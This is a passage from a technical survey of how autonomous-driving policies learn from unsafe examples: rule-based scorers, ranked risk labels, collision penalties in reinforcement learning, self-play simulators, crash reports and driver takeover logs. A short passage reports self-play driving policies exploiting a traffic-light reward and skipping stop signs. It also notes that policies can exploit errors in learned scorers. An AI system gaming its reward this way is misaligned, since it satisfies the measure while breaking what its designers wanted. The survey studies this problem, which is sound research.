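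A scorer can improve the car's driving without improving the policy that proposes the trajectories. Yang and colleagues call this test-time refinement because it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. If all 100 proposed trajectories run into the same unseen obstacle, the scorer has no safe one to choose. The scorer also has to run in the car, and without it DriveFuture's score returns to 34.6. This limitation doesn't apply to Hydra-MDP, where the policy itself chooses from the list of trajectories, or to methods such as DriveDPO that use the rule scores to change the policy.

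### Ranking risks instead of scoring them

One way to address the problem of arbitrary scores is to use rules only to judge which of two things is riskier. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) does this in a system called DRiF. DRiF compares locations on a top-down map of the scene rather than whole trajectories, so it isn't full supervision in the sense used here, but the same idea could apply to a list of candidate trajectories.

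For each moment in the training data, DRiF samples 300 places around the car. Rules sort the risky ones into three classes. The most dangerous are places where the car and another road user would be at the same time. Next come places where their paths cross at different times, and last are places that another road user will occupy. Within a class, a more detailed risk score decides the order. The network learns from pairs of places with the loss

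$$\max\left(0,\;\gamma-y\,(r_i-r_j)\right)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are its predicted risks, $\gamma$ is a margin, and $y$ is 1 if place $i$ is riskier and −1 if it is safer. Say the margin is 1, and the network predicts 0.7 for a spot where the car would meet a cyclist and 0.5 for one that the cyclist crosses later. The loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and it reaches zero when the gap between the two predictions is 1. Nothing in the loss fixes how risky either place is.

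The planner learns from expert driving and shares its image features with the risk map. The risk labels therefore change the policy itself and don't just help to select its output. On Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes, Tian, Liu and colleagues compared DRiF with TransFuser++, the strongest of the other planners in their tests:

| Policy, using four frames | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Routes with a collision |
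|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 85.65 | 69.09% | 22.73% |
| DRiF with absolute risk scores | 85.41 | 70.45% | not given |
| DRiF with ranked pairs | 88.78 | 75.91% | 15.91% |

Ranking clearly worked better than fitting the scores directly, which left the policy about level with TransFuser++. The collision figures correspond to collisions on 35 routes instead of 50. But with a single frame of input, DRiF had collisions on 56 routes and TransFuser++ on 45, so the benefit seems to depend on seeing how other road users move. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much of either difference is due to chance.

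In an ablation without the risk labels, DRiF's driving score drops to 62.40, far below that of TransFuser++, which doesn't use them either. DRiF stops training on object detection in its second stage, so removing the risk labels also removes the only direct supervision about other road users at that point. The drop probably has more to do with losing this supervision than with losing knowledge of risk.

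Ranking removes the need to specify how much worse a collision is than a near miss, but the order still comes from hand-written rules and thresholds. Tian, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their three classes don't cover all the risks of real driving, and they tested the system only in the CARLA simulator. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes taking the comparisons from the structure of recorded safety-critical events instead, which avoids assigning a risk value to every frame. This would reduce the reliance on hand-written rules, but the method only measures risk and does not yet improve driving.

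A risk ranking also doesn't determine how to trade safety against progress. It can show that a fast pass is riskier than a slow one, but someone still has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable for the time saved.

### Human ratings and their cost

People can judge things that are hard to write as rules. Yang and colleagues' examples are whether a lane change is natural and whether a car yields at the right moment. A human rater would also see at once that a car standing still on an empty road is driving badly.

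Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) includes such judgements for rare situations. Its 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, show situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily driving. A policy's plan receives a Rater Feedback Score, and Waymo has released the raters' preferences for the validation segments but not the test set. Waymo designed the score for evaluation, but developers could use the same kind of preferences in training.

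Even with human ratings instead of rule-based grades, the test is open-loop, so nobody finds out how other drivers would have responded to a plan. Raters have to imagine the response. Their guesses are probably more accurate than a replay's assumption that nobody responds, but raters may disagree with each other. A person watching a video also can't reliably tell a gap of 20 centimetres from an overlap of 5, while a simulator computes the distance exactly.

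The main obstacle to having people score every candidate is the number of trajectories. At ten seconds per trajectory, rating 8,192 trajectories for each navtrain sample would take a person about 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of full-time work. Giving each WOD-E2E segment one rating at the same speed would take about 11 hours. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report how much computation their grades required, though Yang and colleagues describe rule-based scores as needing little.

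People therefore can't replace the rules for scoring a full list of trajectories. A developer could instead leave walls, kerbs and parked cars to the simulator and ask people only about merges and other cases where the replayed traffic is unreliable. A developer could also train a model on a limited number of human comparisons and use it to score the rest, as DriveCritic (Yang et al.) does with a vision-language model. Its scores cost far less than human ones, but they are predictions of what people would prefer, and a policy trained against them can learn to exploit their errors.

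## Learning from collisions in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a driving policy produces its own unsafe examples. It drives in a simulator, sometimes crashes, and receives a penalty that makes the actions before the crash less likely. As in DAgger, the policy practises in situations that its own driving creates, but it also gets negative feedback, which DAgger doesn't provide.

A basic version of the training repeats four steps:

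1. The policy drives through a simulated scene, drawing each action at random from its current probabilities.
2. A reward function scores the run, for example with points for progress and a penalty for a collision.
3. The algorithm compares the total with a baseline, usually the reward it expected from that situation.
4. If the total is above the baseline, the algorithm makes the actions in that run more likely. If it is below, it makes them less likely.

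Each run changes the network's parameters in the direction

$$(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where R is the total reward, b the baseline, and ∇ log π the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. Suppose the policy passes a parked car cleanly in 90% of runs, for a reward of 1, and scrapes it in 10%, for a reward of −5. The average is 0.4. With that as the baseline, a clean pass counts as +0.6 and a scrape as −5.4, so one scrape has nine times the weight of one clean pass.

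### Adding a collision penalty to imitation

The reference experiment comes from Waymo and Google. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward from the policy's own simulated driving, with later rewards counting for less (γ is below 1). The second is ordinary behavioural cloning on the recordings, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but elsewhere it is guided mainly by the reward.

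Because imitation already teaches normal driving, the reward covers only safety:

$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\min\big(\max(e-1,\,-2),\,0\big)$$

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, negative if the car is off the road. A car that passes 40 centimetres from a parked vehicle, well away from the edge, gets −0.6 at each step. At one centimetre it gets −0.99. The penalty therefore starts before contact and depends on sideways clearance, unlike the rules in NAVSIM. Lu and colleagues found that this penalty led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or road departure.

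They also sorted the scenes by difficulty. A classifier trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples predicted whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in a given segment. They used its scores to pick the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate collection of 4 million segments. A run counted as a failure if the car touched anything or left the road.

The table shows policies trained on the hardest 10%, the training set that worked best for every method. MGAIL is related to GAIL, so it trains in the simulator to drive like the expert, without a collision penalty.

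| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Route covered (full set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and rewards (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On a test set of the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than behavioural cloning, averaged over three training runs. The set has about 1,200 segments, of which BC-SAC failed roughly 31 and MGAIL roughly 51.

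Imitation alone did as well as BC-SAC on the full test set, provided that the policy was trained in the simulator. MGAIL, which trains this way, failed in 2.45% of segments and BC-SAC in 2.81%, a difference of about one standard deviation across training runs. When both were trained on the whole dataset instead of the hardest 10%, MGAIL's lead was larger (2.48% against 3.35%). MGAIL also covered more of the route, so some of BC-SAC's safety in hard scenes may come from driving a shorter distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making BC-SAC much less safe.

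Selecting harder recordings helped about as much as the penalty did. Behavioural cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest test scenes when trained on the whole dataset and in 5.79% when trained on the hardest 10% of it, a relative drop of 41% without any negative feedback. The harder training scenes come from the same collection as the hard test scenes, which may explain part of the improvement.

The penalty changed the kinds of failure in a sample of 40 from each policy. MGAIL clipped something with the side of the car in 16 failures and BC-SAC in 8. MGAIL left the road in 8 and BC-SAC in 2. However, BC-SAC, whose reward does not take lanes into account, had 7 collisions after straying into another lane, and MGAIL had none. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have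 braked, so the test probably makes BC-SAC look somewhat worse than it is.

### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

A good policy crashes so rarely that the penalty becomes a poor training signal. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, described the problem with an overtaking manoeuvre. Every run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking went, and an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by about pr. When pr is tiny, the learner can gain more from overtaking recklessly than it loses in accidents, so r has to be at least about 1/p. The variance of the reward is then about

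$$pr^2\approx p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2}=\frac{1}{p}$$

If the probability of an accident is one in a million per run, the penalty has to be about 1,000,000 to lower the average reward by 1. The variance of the reward is then also about 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while the average is of ordinary size. There is a 37% chance that a million runs contain no accident, in which case the learner receives no penalty from which to learn caution.

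If another policy crashes twice as often as this one, their average rewards differ by 1. Each policy would need about 12 million runs ((1,000,000 + 2,000,000)/0.25) for that difference to be twice its standard error. Those runs would only distinguish two finished policies, whereas training requires working out which of thousands of small changes to the network would help.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety has to be enforced outside the learned policy. In their design, the policy chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A conventional planner then finds a trajectory that fits these choices and rejects any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) goes further and restricts the learner to actions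 already judged safe, so it never receives the collision penalty. Such a policy needs no unsafe examples, but its safety depends on how reliably the check rules out unsafe actions.

One reply to the variance argument is that the penalty needs to be near 1/p only if the policy gains something by taking the risk. When a small steering correction would prevent a crash without making the drive any worse, even a modest penalty favours the correction, although the learner still has to encounter the crash. Another reply is that training on hard scenes makes crashes more common. If one run in a hundred ends in an accident, a penalty of 100 is enough and the variance is about 100. Lu and colleagues' reward also penalises close passes, which happen far more often than collisions.

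These remedies have drawbacks. A policy trained mostly on dangerous scenes may become too timid in ordinary ones. BC-SAC covered 95% of the route when trained on all the data and 75% when trained on the hardest 1%, though the second figure varied widely between runs. A penalty for closeness also relies on closeness indicating danger, which it doesn't always do in slow, dense traffic.

### Training without human driving

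Fast simulators can generate rare events by simulating very large amounts of driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the policy control all the traffic. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, the 12 million runs in the example above would take about five minutes if each lasted ten seconds. With an accident probability of one in a billion, the same comparison would take nearly four days.

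GIGAFLOW places up to 150 road users on variations of eight synthetic maps and gives each one a destination. The reward function rewards reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and it penalizes running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. Each road user gets its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A policy receives its own reward weights but not those of other road users, so it has to cope with bad drivers it cannot identify in advance.

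The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days. The policy learned without human driving data, and it receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly rather than from camera images. It nevertheless beat the previous best methods on the benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings).

In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged that five were its fault and avoidable. Most of the others happened because a simulated driver hit the car or because the scenario began with a collision. They also reviewed the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and blamed none on the policy. An independent review might find the policy at fault more often, but some collisions, such as one with a pedestrian who appears inside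 the car, would be hard to blame on it.

In its own simulator, the finished policy drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Even if it had driven that well throughout training, it would have had about 500 incidents. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so the real number must be far higher.

### From object positions to camera images

Reinforcement learning takes much more computation when the policy's input is images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore use two networks. A small teacher receives object positions and learns by self-play for 25 billion steps, with rewards modelled on GIGAFLOW's. A larger student then drives from simple rendered images that show vehicles as boxes. It copies the teacher's trajectories, as in Da Col and colleagues' method, but controls every vehicle in the scene. In a test with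 a smaller image network, this approach reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning.

Finally, the student must learn to process real photographs. Rowe and colleagues paired real images with box-world versions of the same scenes and retrained only the image network, so that both versions of a scene produced similar internal signals. They never used human trajectories as targets.

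The most informative comparison uses a planner that outputs one trajectory, because the other version chooses among 64 proposals by predicted PDMS and so also learns from rule-based grades. On HUGSIM, the single-trajectory student scored 33.2, and the same architecture trained to copy humans scored 20.7. On navhard, they scored 29.5 and 25.5. But the student's collision score was worse in navhard's real scenes (90.2 against 96.1). In the displaced views it was slightly better (80.4 against 79.0), and road keeping improved more. Practice in simulation thus helped the student recover from unusual positions but didn't make it better at avoiding other vehicles in ordinary recorded scenes.

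*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, also uses a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, starts from random parameters and learns in scenes built from 922,703 nuPlan recordings. Half the scenes replay the recorded traffic, and the other half use simple rule-based drivers that follow the car in front. The simulator also makes a small share of the vehicles ahead brake suddenly, at up to 10 metres per second squared. Only one car per scene learns in the main version, so that version isn't self-play. A self-play version scored almost the same on nuPlan (93.1 on average, against 93.0).

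Training took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors and covered about 470 million simulated runs of 22 seconds, or 330 years of driving. Xiaomi doesn't report how many of the runs ended in collisions. If one in a hundred did, the teacher would have learned from nearly 5 million collisions.

The teacher scored above the recorded human driving in all six nuPlan tests. Three are unfair to the human, because the surrounding traffic reacts to the car while the recorded driving stays fixed. In the other three the teacher's lead was smaller, with scores of 95.2 to the human's 93.5, 90.0 to 86.0, and 94.5 to 94.0.

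The camera-based student, DriveZero, learns to copy the teacher's trajectories in recorded scenes and doesn't drive during training. It also learns to score its own 64 proposals with the PDMS rules. It reached 94.8 on navtest, the same as the human drivers, and 51.5 on navhard. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised these scores to 95.3 and 57.1, and its HUGSIM score from 39.4 to 46.6.

These are excellent results, but one of Xiaomi's own comparisons suggests that the teacher's driving explains only a little of them. With a smaller image network, changing only the trajectories that the student copied gave these navtest scores:

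| Trajectories copied | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.8 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| Teacher | 98.6 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| Teacher, with additional destinations | 99.2 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.4 |

In the same scenes, the teacher was no better an example to imitate than the human. It became more useful when Xiaomi had it drive to other destinations, since a recording shows only the route the human took. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs seen in other policies. Repeating the comparison on HUGSIM, where recovery matters more, would be more informative.

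### What the reward leaves out

A policy trained by reward learns what the reward measures, and any other behavior it needs has to come from another source. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on the map of a real city, using a method similar to GIGAFLOW's. Their policies fell short of GIGAFLOW's results, and Sisask et al. traced the gap to specific faults. For example, the policies exploited the traffic-light reward and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

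Penalizing a policy for running red lights can lower its benchmark score. Xiaomi's main teacher gets no such penalty. In a separate experiment, adding one reduced violations from 3.9% to 2.0% of scenes but lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, so a policy that stops at red lights makes less progress and gets no credit for stopping. Choosing between the two policies by nuPlan score would therefore favor the one that runs more red lights.

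The size of each penalty matters too. Xiaomi's teacher can earn up to 1 for driving well throughout a run and 0.5 for reaching its destination, while a collision subtracts 1 and ends the run. Suppose waiting behind an obstacle earns 1 and passing it earns 1.5, but a crash halfway through leaves the car with −0.5. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, passing earns more on average if the chance of a crash is below 25%, close to the 27% threshold under PDMS in the earlier example. The teacher probably doesn't face this choice often, since it avoids collisions in about 98% or 99% of nuPlan scenarios, but the reward doesn't prevent it from taking the risk.

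Recordings of human driving can fill some of these gaps. In Waymo's experiment, the policy trained on rewards alone swerved more, accelerated abruptly and covered just 71% of the route. Adding imitation made its steering and acceleration much more like the experts', though the reward had no term for steering or acceleration.

### Driving among people

Self-play can also produce habits that work only among copies of the same policy. For example, at every merge, two cars might both drive toward the gap until the one on the left yields. They would never collide, so they would never receive a penalty, but a human driver on the left may not yield. More self-play would only reinforce the habit.

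Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as a key limitation of pure self-play. To address this, they reward the policy for reaching its goal safely and keep its behaviour close to that in just 30 minutes of human driving data. They report that the resulting policies coordinate with human trajectories not used in training. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model trained on human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

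Some results still support pure self-play. GIGAFLOW's random reward weights make it harder for the policy to rely on one shared convention, and the policy did well among simulated drivers not seen in training. *TerraZero* (2026), from the company Applied Intuition, reports that self-play policies trained without human demonstrations score highest on a standard nuPlan test and on a harder one with more interaction. Neither result is conclusive, because the other vehicles in most of these tests follow simple rules or recorded paths and don't negotiate as people do.

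The simulators also leave out much of what a car sees on the road. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes and lines can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Their teacher can also see road users that are hidden from the student's camera, so the student can't infer some of the teacher's corrections from the image. Transfer to real images also depended heavily on a loss that aligned the internal signals for real and rendered images. Without it, the student's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

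Developers can train with noisy inputs to narrow the gap. GIGAFLOW adds noise to the car's own state and hides some road users, and its policy handled the imperfect object data in nuPlan and Waymax. Xiaomi went further and ran a version of DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars. It trained this version by self-play on its own recordings, mixing in errors from the cars' real object detectors. The company demonstrated it on a crowded city road but gives no collision or takeover rates, so the demonstration shows that transfer is possible but not how safe the policy is.

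PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, combines self-play with a separate, fixed safety layer that checks the learned planner's proposed trajectories for collisions before the lorry follows one (PlusAI, 2026). This is close to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommended, although the source is the company's own account of its product.

### Penalties or practice

Compared with behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning adds both penalties and closed-loop practice, so its gains could come from either. Waymo's results allow a rough estimate of each effect. On the hardest 1% of scenes, the failure rate was 5.8% with behavioural cloning, 4.2% with closed-loop imitation, and 2.6% when rewards were added, so practice and penalties each account for about 1.6 points of the improvement. On the full test set, practice accounts for all of it.

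The split is only approximate because MGAIL and BC-SAC also use different learning algorithms. A proper control would run BC-SAC without the collision penalty. Lu and colleagues ran a related test by varying the weights of the collision and road-edge penalties. A balance between the two gave the fewest failures, which suggests that the policy's gains depend on what is penalized and don't come from practice alone.

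Rowe and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gains come more from practice than from penalties. On HUGSIM, a student trained by behavioural cloning in their simulator scored 18.6. Letting it drive while the teacher corrected it raised the score to 30.1, and letting it control all the vehicles raised it to 33.2. The student only copies trajectories and never receives a collision penalty itself. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues similarly used guided runs to more than halve collisions without penalties.

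However, the corrections in Rowe and colleagues' experiment come from a teacher that learned partly from collisions. A careful human driver or a rule-based planner could in principle provide them instead, but the student trained for 150 million steps, which is too many for a human to label, and a planner needs a rule for every situation. Penalties can therefore help produce good demonstrations where no human has driven, even if the final policy learns only from those demonstrations.

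The evidence suggests that collision penalties help most in close encounters, where a difference of a few tens of centimetres can determine whether the car hits something and human recordings contain few examples. In ordinary traffic, they appear to add little for a policy that already practises and copies good driving. Pure self-play has no human driving to copy, so the policy depends on the collision penalty to learn how much room to leave.

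## Crash reports and driver takeovers

The collisions in the previous section were simulated, as were those in DeepAccident, one of the test sets for SafeAlign-VLA. Real crashes and near misses don't depend on a simulator's assumptions about other drivers, but they are harder to learn from. Crash reports describe the event in words, without camera images, and takeover logs from cars on the road include images but usually not the driver's reason for stepping in.

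### Crash reports as precedents

In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model about 1,400 crash reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to help it judge whether a proposed driving action is acceptable. They acknowledge that such reports can't train a driving policy directly. Other researchers have turned crash reports into simulations, but Patrikar and colleagues consider it unclear how realistic these are.

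The system works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each report from one driver's point of view. "V2", for example, becomes "the car in front", and compass directions become relative ones.
2. The model sorts the result into separate descriptions of the road, the driver's car, the other road users, what each of them did and whether they collided.
3. Ordinary drives from the nuScenes dataset go through automatic captioning and end up in a similar format.
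4. For a new scene and a proposed action, the system retrieves the reports and drives that resemble them most.
5. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, receives these precedents together with a front camera image and a description of the scene. It then labels the action unsafe, safe or reasonable.

A "safe" action here is legal and harmless but not what a reasonable driver would choose, such as stopping on a clear road. A "reasonable" action is legal, harmless and one that a driver would probably take. Separating the two shows whether the judge misclassifies normal, assertive driving as dangerous.

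In step 4, the system measures how similar two scenes are with

$$S=\sum_t w_t\,c_t$$

where $t$ stands for the car, the other road users or the road, $c_t$ is the similarity between the closest descriptions of that kind, and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, and a crash report matches a new scene at 0.9 for the road, 0.9 for the car and 0.3 for the other road users. The total is 0.7. The system may therefore retrieve a crash with a cyclist at a similar junction when the danger in the new scene is a lorry.

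Human annotators labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and action, 425 with each of the three labels. For each label, the table shows the judge's recall, which is the share of those actions it classified correctly. Random guessing would give about 33%.

| Precedents | Recall of reasonable actions | Recall of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary drives only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary drives and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

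Crash reports made the judge much less over-cautious but worse at spotting danger. Compared with training on ordinary drives alone, training with crash reports led it to recognise about 110 more of the 425 reasonable actions but miss about 77 more of the unsafe ones.

This exchange may be worthwhile even for a system meant to stop dangerous plans. Missing a dangerous action is usually worse than rejecting a good one, but the test contains as many unsafe actions as reasonable ones, and a decent policy would propose far fewer unsafe ones. With only ordinary drives to consult, the judge called 41% of the reasonable actions unsafe. If a policy proposed 990 reasonable actions and 10 unsafe ones, that judge would catch about 7 of the 10 but raise about 400 false alarms, so a car that obeyed it would make very little progress.

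Patrikar and colleagues noticed that many of the missed dangers occurred when the retrieved crash reports did not closely match the scene. The judge may have treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence that the action was safe. They expect a larger collection of reports to reduce this problem, which is plausible but untested. OSIL, the offline method that learns from a few marked recordings, also performed worse with fewer bad examples.

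The crash reports may also have made the judge more lenient in general. With them, it labeled 53% of the reasonable actions reasonable, but also 36% of the unsafe ones. In an extended version, the judge proposed alternative actions and looked up precedents for each before deciding. This cut the 36% to 24% without lowering the 53%, so the extra steps improved its ability to distinguish reasonable actions from unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues don't report a run of this version without crash reports.

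The experiment tested how well GPT-4o judged broad actions such as "nudge left". The model's parameters stayed the same, and it never controlled a car. The correct labels were people's opinions of a scene, and nobody observed what the actions would have led to. The results suggest that accounts of crashes contain information about the limits of acceptable driving that ordinary drives lack, but they don't show that a policy trained on this information would crash less often.

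### What a takeover reveals

A takeover log contains sensor data, so developers can train a policy on it directly. The system's driving before the takeover may serve as a negative example, and the driver's correction may serve as a recovery example. But an ordinary driver takes over to deal with the traffic and, unlike an expert who corrects a policy during training, isn't trying to produce good training data.

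Drivers often take over late. Suppose an automated car approaches a stationary queue at 15 metres per second. Gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would stop it in 45 metres. The driver waits to see whether the car will react, takes control 20 metres from the queue, and has to brake at more than 5.6 metres per second squared. A policy that copies the whole recording learns to hold its speed for too long and then brake hard.

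Other takeovers are unnecessary. A driver may take over because they don't trust a plan that would have worked, and since the car never carries out the plan, nobody can tell from the log whether the takeover was needed. Treating every takeover as a negative example would train the policy against some good driving.

Many takeovers also have little to do with danger. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems, lane changes 33.5% and obstacle avoidance 22.3%. A car that misses its turn may still have been driving safely.

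The absence of a takeover does not clearly show approval either. The driver may not be paying attention, or may drive badly in the same way as the system. For example, someone who likes to speed has no reason to take over from a speeding car.

Even when the driver was right to step in, the log contains no correct action for the seconds before the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* includes those seconds in its training data but labels them with a written description instead of a trajectory, so that the model learns to recognise the danger earlier.

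### Takeovers by a simulated expert

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) avoids most of these ambiguities by simulating the driver as well. The policy drives in CARLA while PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that is given the true position of every road user, runs alongside it. The expert takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. *TakeAD* then discards the few cases in which the expert itself crashes, leaves the route or gets stuck.

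This expert never loses concentration, but it can still take over needlessly. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the expert would have steered right, the difference in steering triggers a takeover even if both ways are safe.

Training has two stages. In the first, the policy imitates the expert's corrections along with its original demonstrations, as in DAgger. The second uses SimPO, a relative of the preference method in DriveDPO. It treats the expert's action $a_w$ as preferred and the policy's own most probable action $a_l$ as rejected:

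$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_w)-\beta\log\pi(a_l)-\gamma\big)+\log\sigma(-\gamma)$$

Both β and γ are 0.1. If the expert brakes when the policy gives braking a probability of 10% and carrying on 60%, the loss is 0.098. Once braking is the policy's most probable action, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the same and the loss is zero, so training stops making braking more probable.

Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes. The driving score combines the distance completed with deductions for violations.

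| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation of the expert only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both, over several rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Adding preferences to imitation raised the success rate by about 5 points, or roughly 11 routes. Liu and colleagues say this is because imitation makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones. That may be right, but the imitation stage also goes only once through a mixture of takeovers and ordinary demonstrations, while the preference stage goes ten times through the latest takeovers alone. Since the preference loss also raises the probability of the expert's action, part of its benefit could come from extra training on the corrections. Training the policy to imitate those same takeovers ten times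 would be a fairer comparison.

Repeating the whole process helped more than adding preferences did. In each round, Liu and colleagues collected between about 5,800 and 8,600 new samples from the latest policy, so the data reflected its current mistakes. Performance levelled off after the fourth round. The success rate rose from 36.67% to 56.67% in emergency braking scenarios and from 13.33% to 35.56% in overtaking scenarios.

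The inertia problem persisted despite the takeovers, especially at traffic lights, and Liu and colleagues kept a hand-written rule that makes a stationary car creep forward after 2.5 seconds if no vehicle is in front. They attribute the problem to the underlying network, which detects traffic lights but does not explicitly recognise their colour.

### Failures from road testing

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used failures from real roads in *SpanVLA*, a project involving researchers at the self-driving car company Motional. The team collected 3,000 scenarios in which a car drove poorly during early road tests and 3,000 in which an expert driver corrected the car, alongside 30,000 examples of good driving in complex situations.

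SpanVLA is a vision-language-action model, like SafeAlign-VLA. After ordinary imitation, Zhou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{driving}}-w_N\,r_{\text{negative}}+w_R\,r_{\text{recovery}}-\lambda\,r_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The driving reward is based on PDMS. For negative examples, the second term penalises plans that come close to the recorded bad trajectory. For recovery examples, the third term rewards plans close to the expert's correction. The last term discourages needlessly long written reasoning. The policy generates 64 answers for each scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

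The penalty applies only within a limited distance of the bad trajectory, which prevents the runaway steering that Beck and colleagues described. PDMS also gives the policy some indication of which alternative is better. Zhou and colleagues stopped using the recorded car's progress as a reference for negative examples, because a car that drove badly may have travelled too far or not far enough.

Reinforcement learning raised SpanVLA's PDMS on navtest from 82.1 to 90.3. The project page by Zhou and colleagues describes this as a 10% improvement with positive, negative and recovery samples, but much of the gain could come from the PDMS reward on ordinary scenes, which needs no negative examples.

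Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They fixed the amount of training at 6,000 samples, used good driving for the first 2,000 and varied the mixture in the remaining 4,000. Mixtures with negative and recovery examples scored best, and because the total was fixed, the gains did not come from more data. Adding more negatives brought diminishing returns, and replacing a moderate number of them with recovery examples worked best.

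Some of the negative examples show hesitation rather than danger. In one, the car waits too long to merge before a construction zone and has to stop. In another, it hesitates over a lane change. Training on such cases can make a policy more decisive and so raise its PDMS progress score. A higher PDMS therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy learned to avoid collisions.

### Takeovers from production cars

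Ren and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they used takeovers from production cars and measured the effect of the negative signal separately. The cars automatically save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, and the researchers kept 11,162 of these recordings after removing those with missing or broken data. One of the lead researchers has a contact address at the Chinese carmaker Changan.

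Their method addresses late and needless takeovers by choosing a new target for the seconds before the driver stepped in:

1. Copy the driver's correction and start it earlier, in five steps from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.
2. Add the 32 trajectories that the deployed policy proposed, and three randomly altered versions of each.
3. Train a second network, the scorer, to rank all these candidates.
4. In the six seconds before a takeover, replace the recorded trajectory if another candidate scores clearly higher.
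5. Train the policy to imitate the resulting targets.

Starting a correction earlier doesn't always improve it. In the example with the queue, shifting the manoeuvre 1.5 seconds earlier makes the car brake just as hard and stop 22.5 metres too soon. Ren and colleagues also show shifted trajectories that leave the road on bends. The policy's own proposals provide alternatives in such cases. They include the original plan, so a needless takeover doesn't have to change the target.

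The negative feedback goes to the scorer. In normal driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to favour the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and a second loss lowers the score of the recorded trajectory:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,s-\bar{s}}\right)$$

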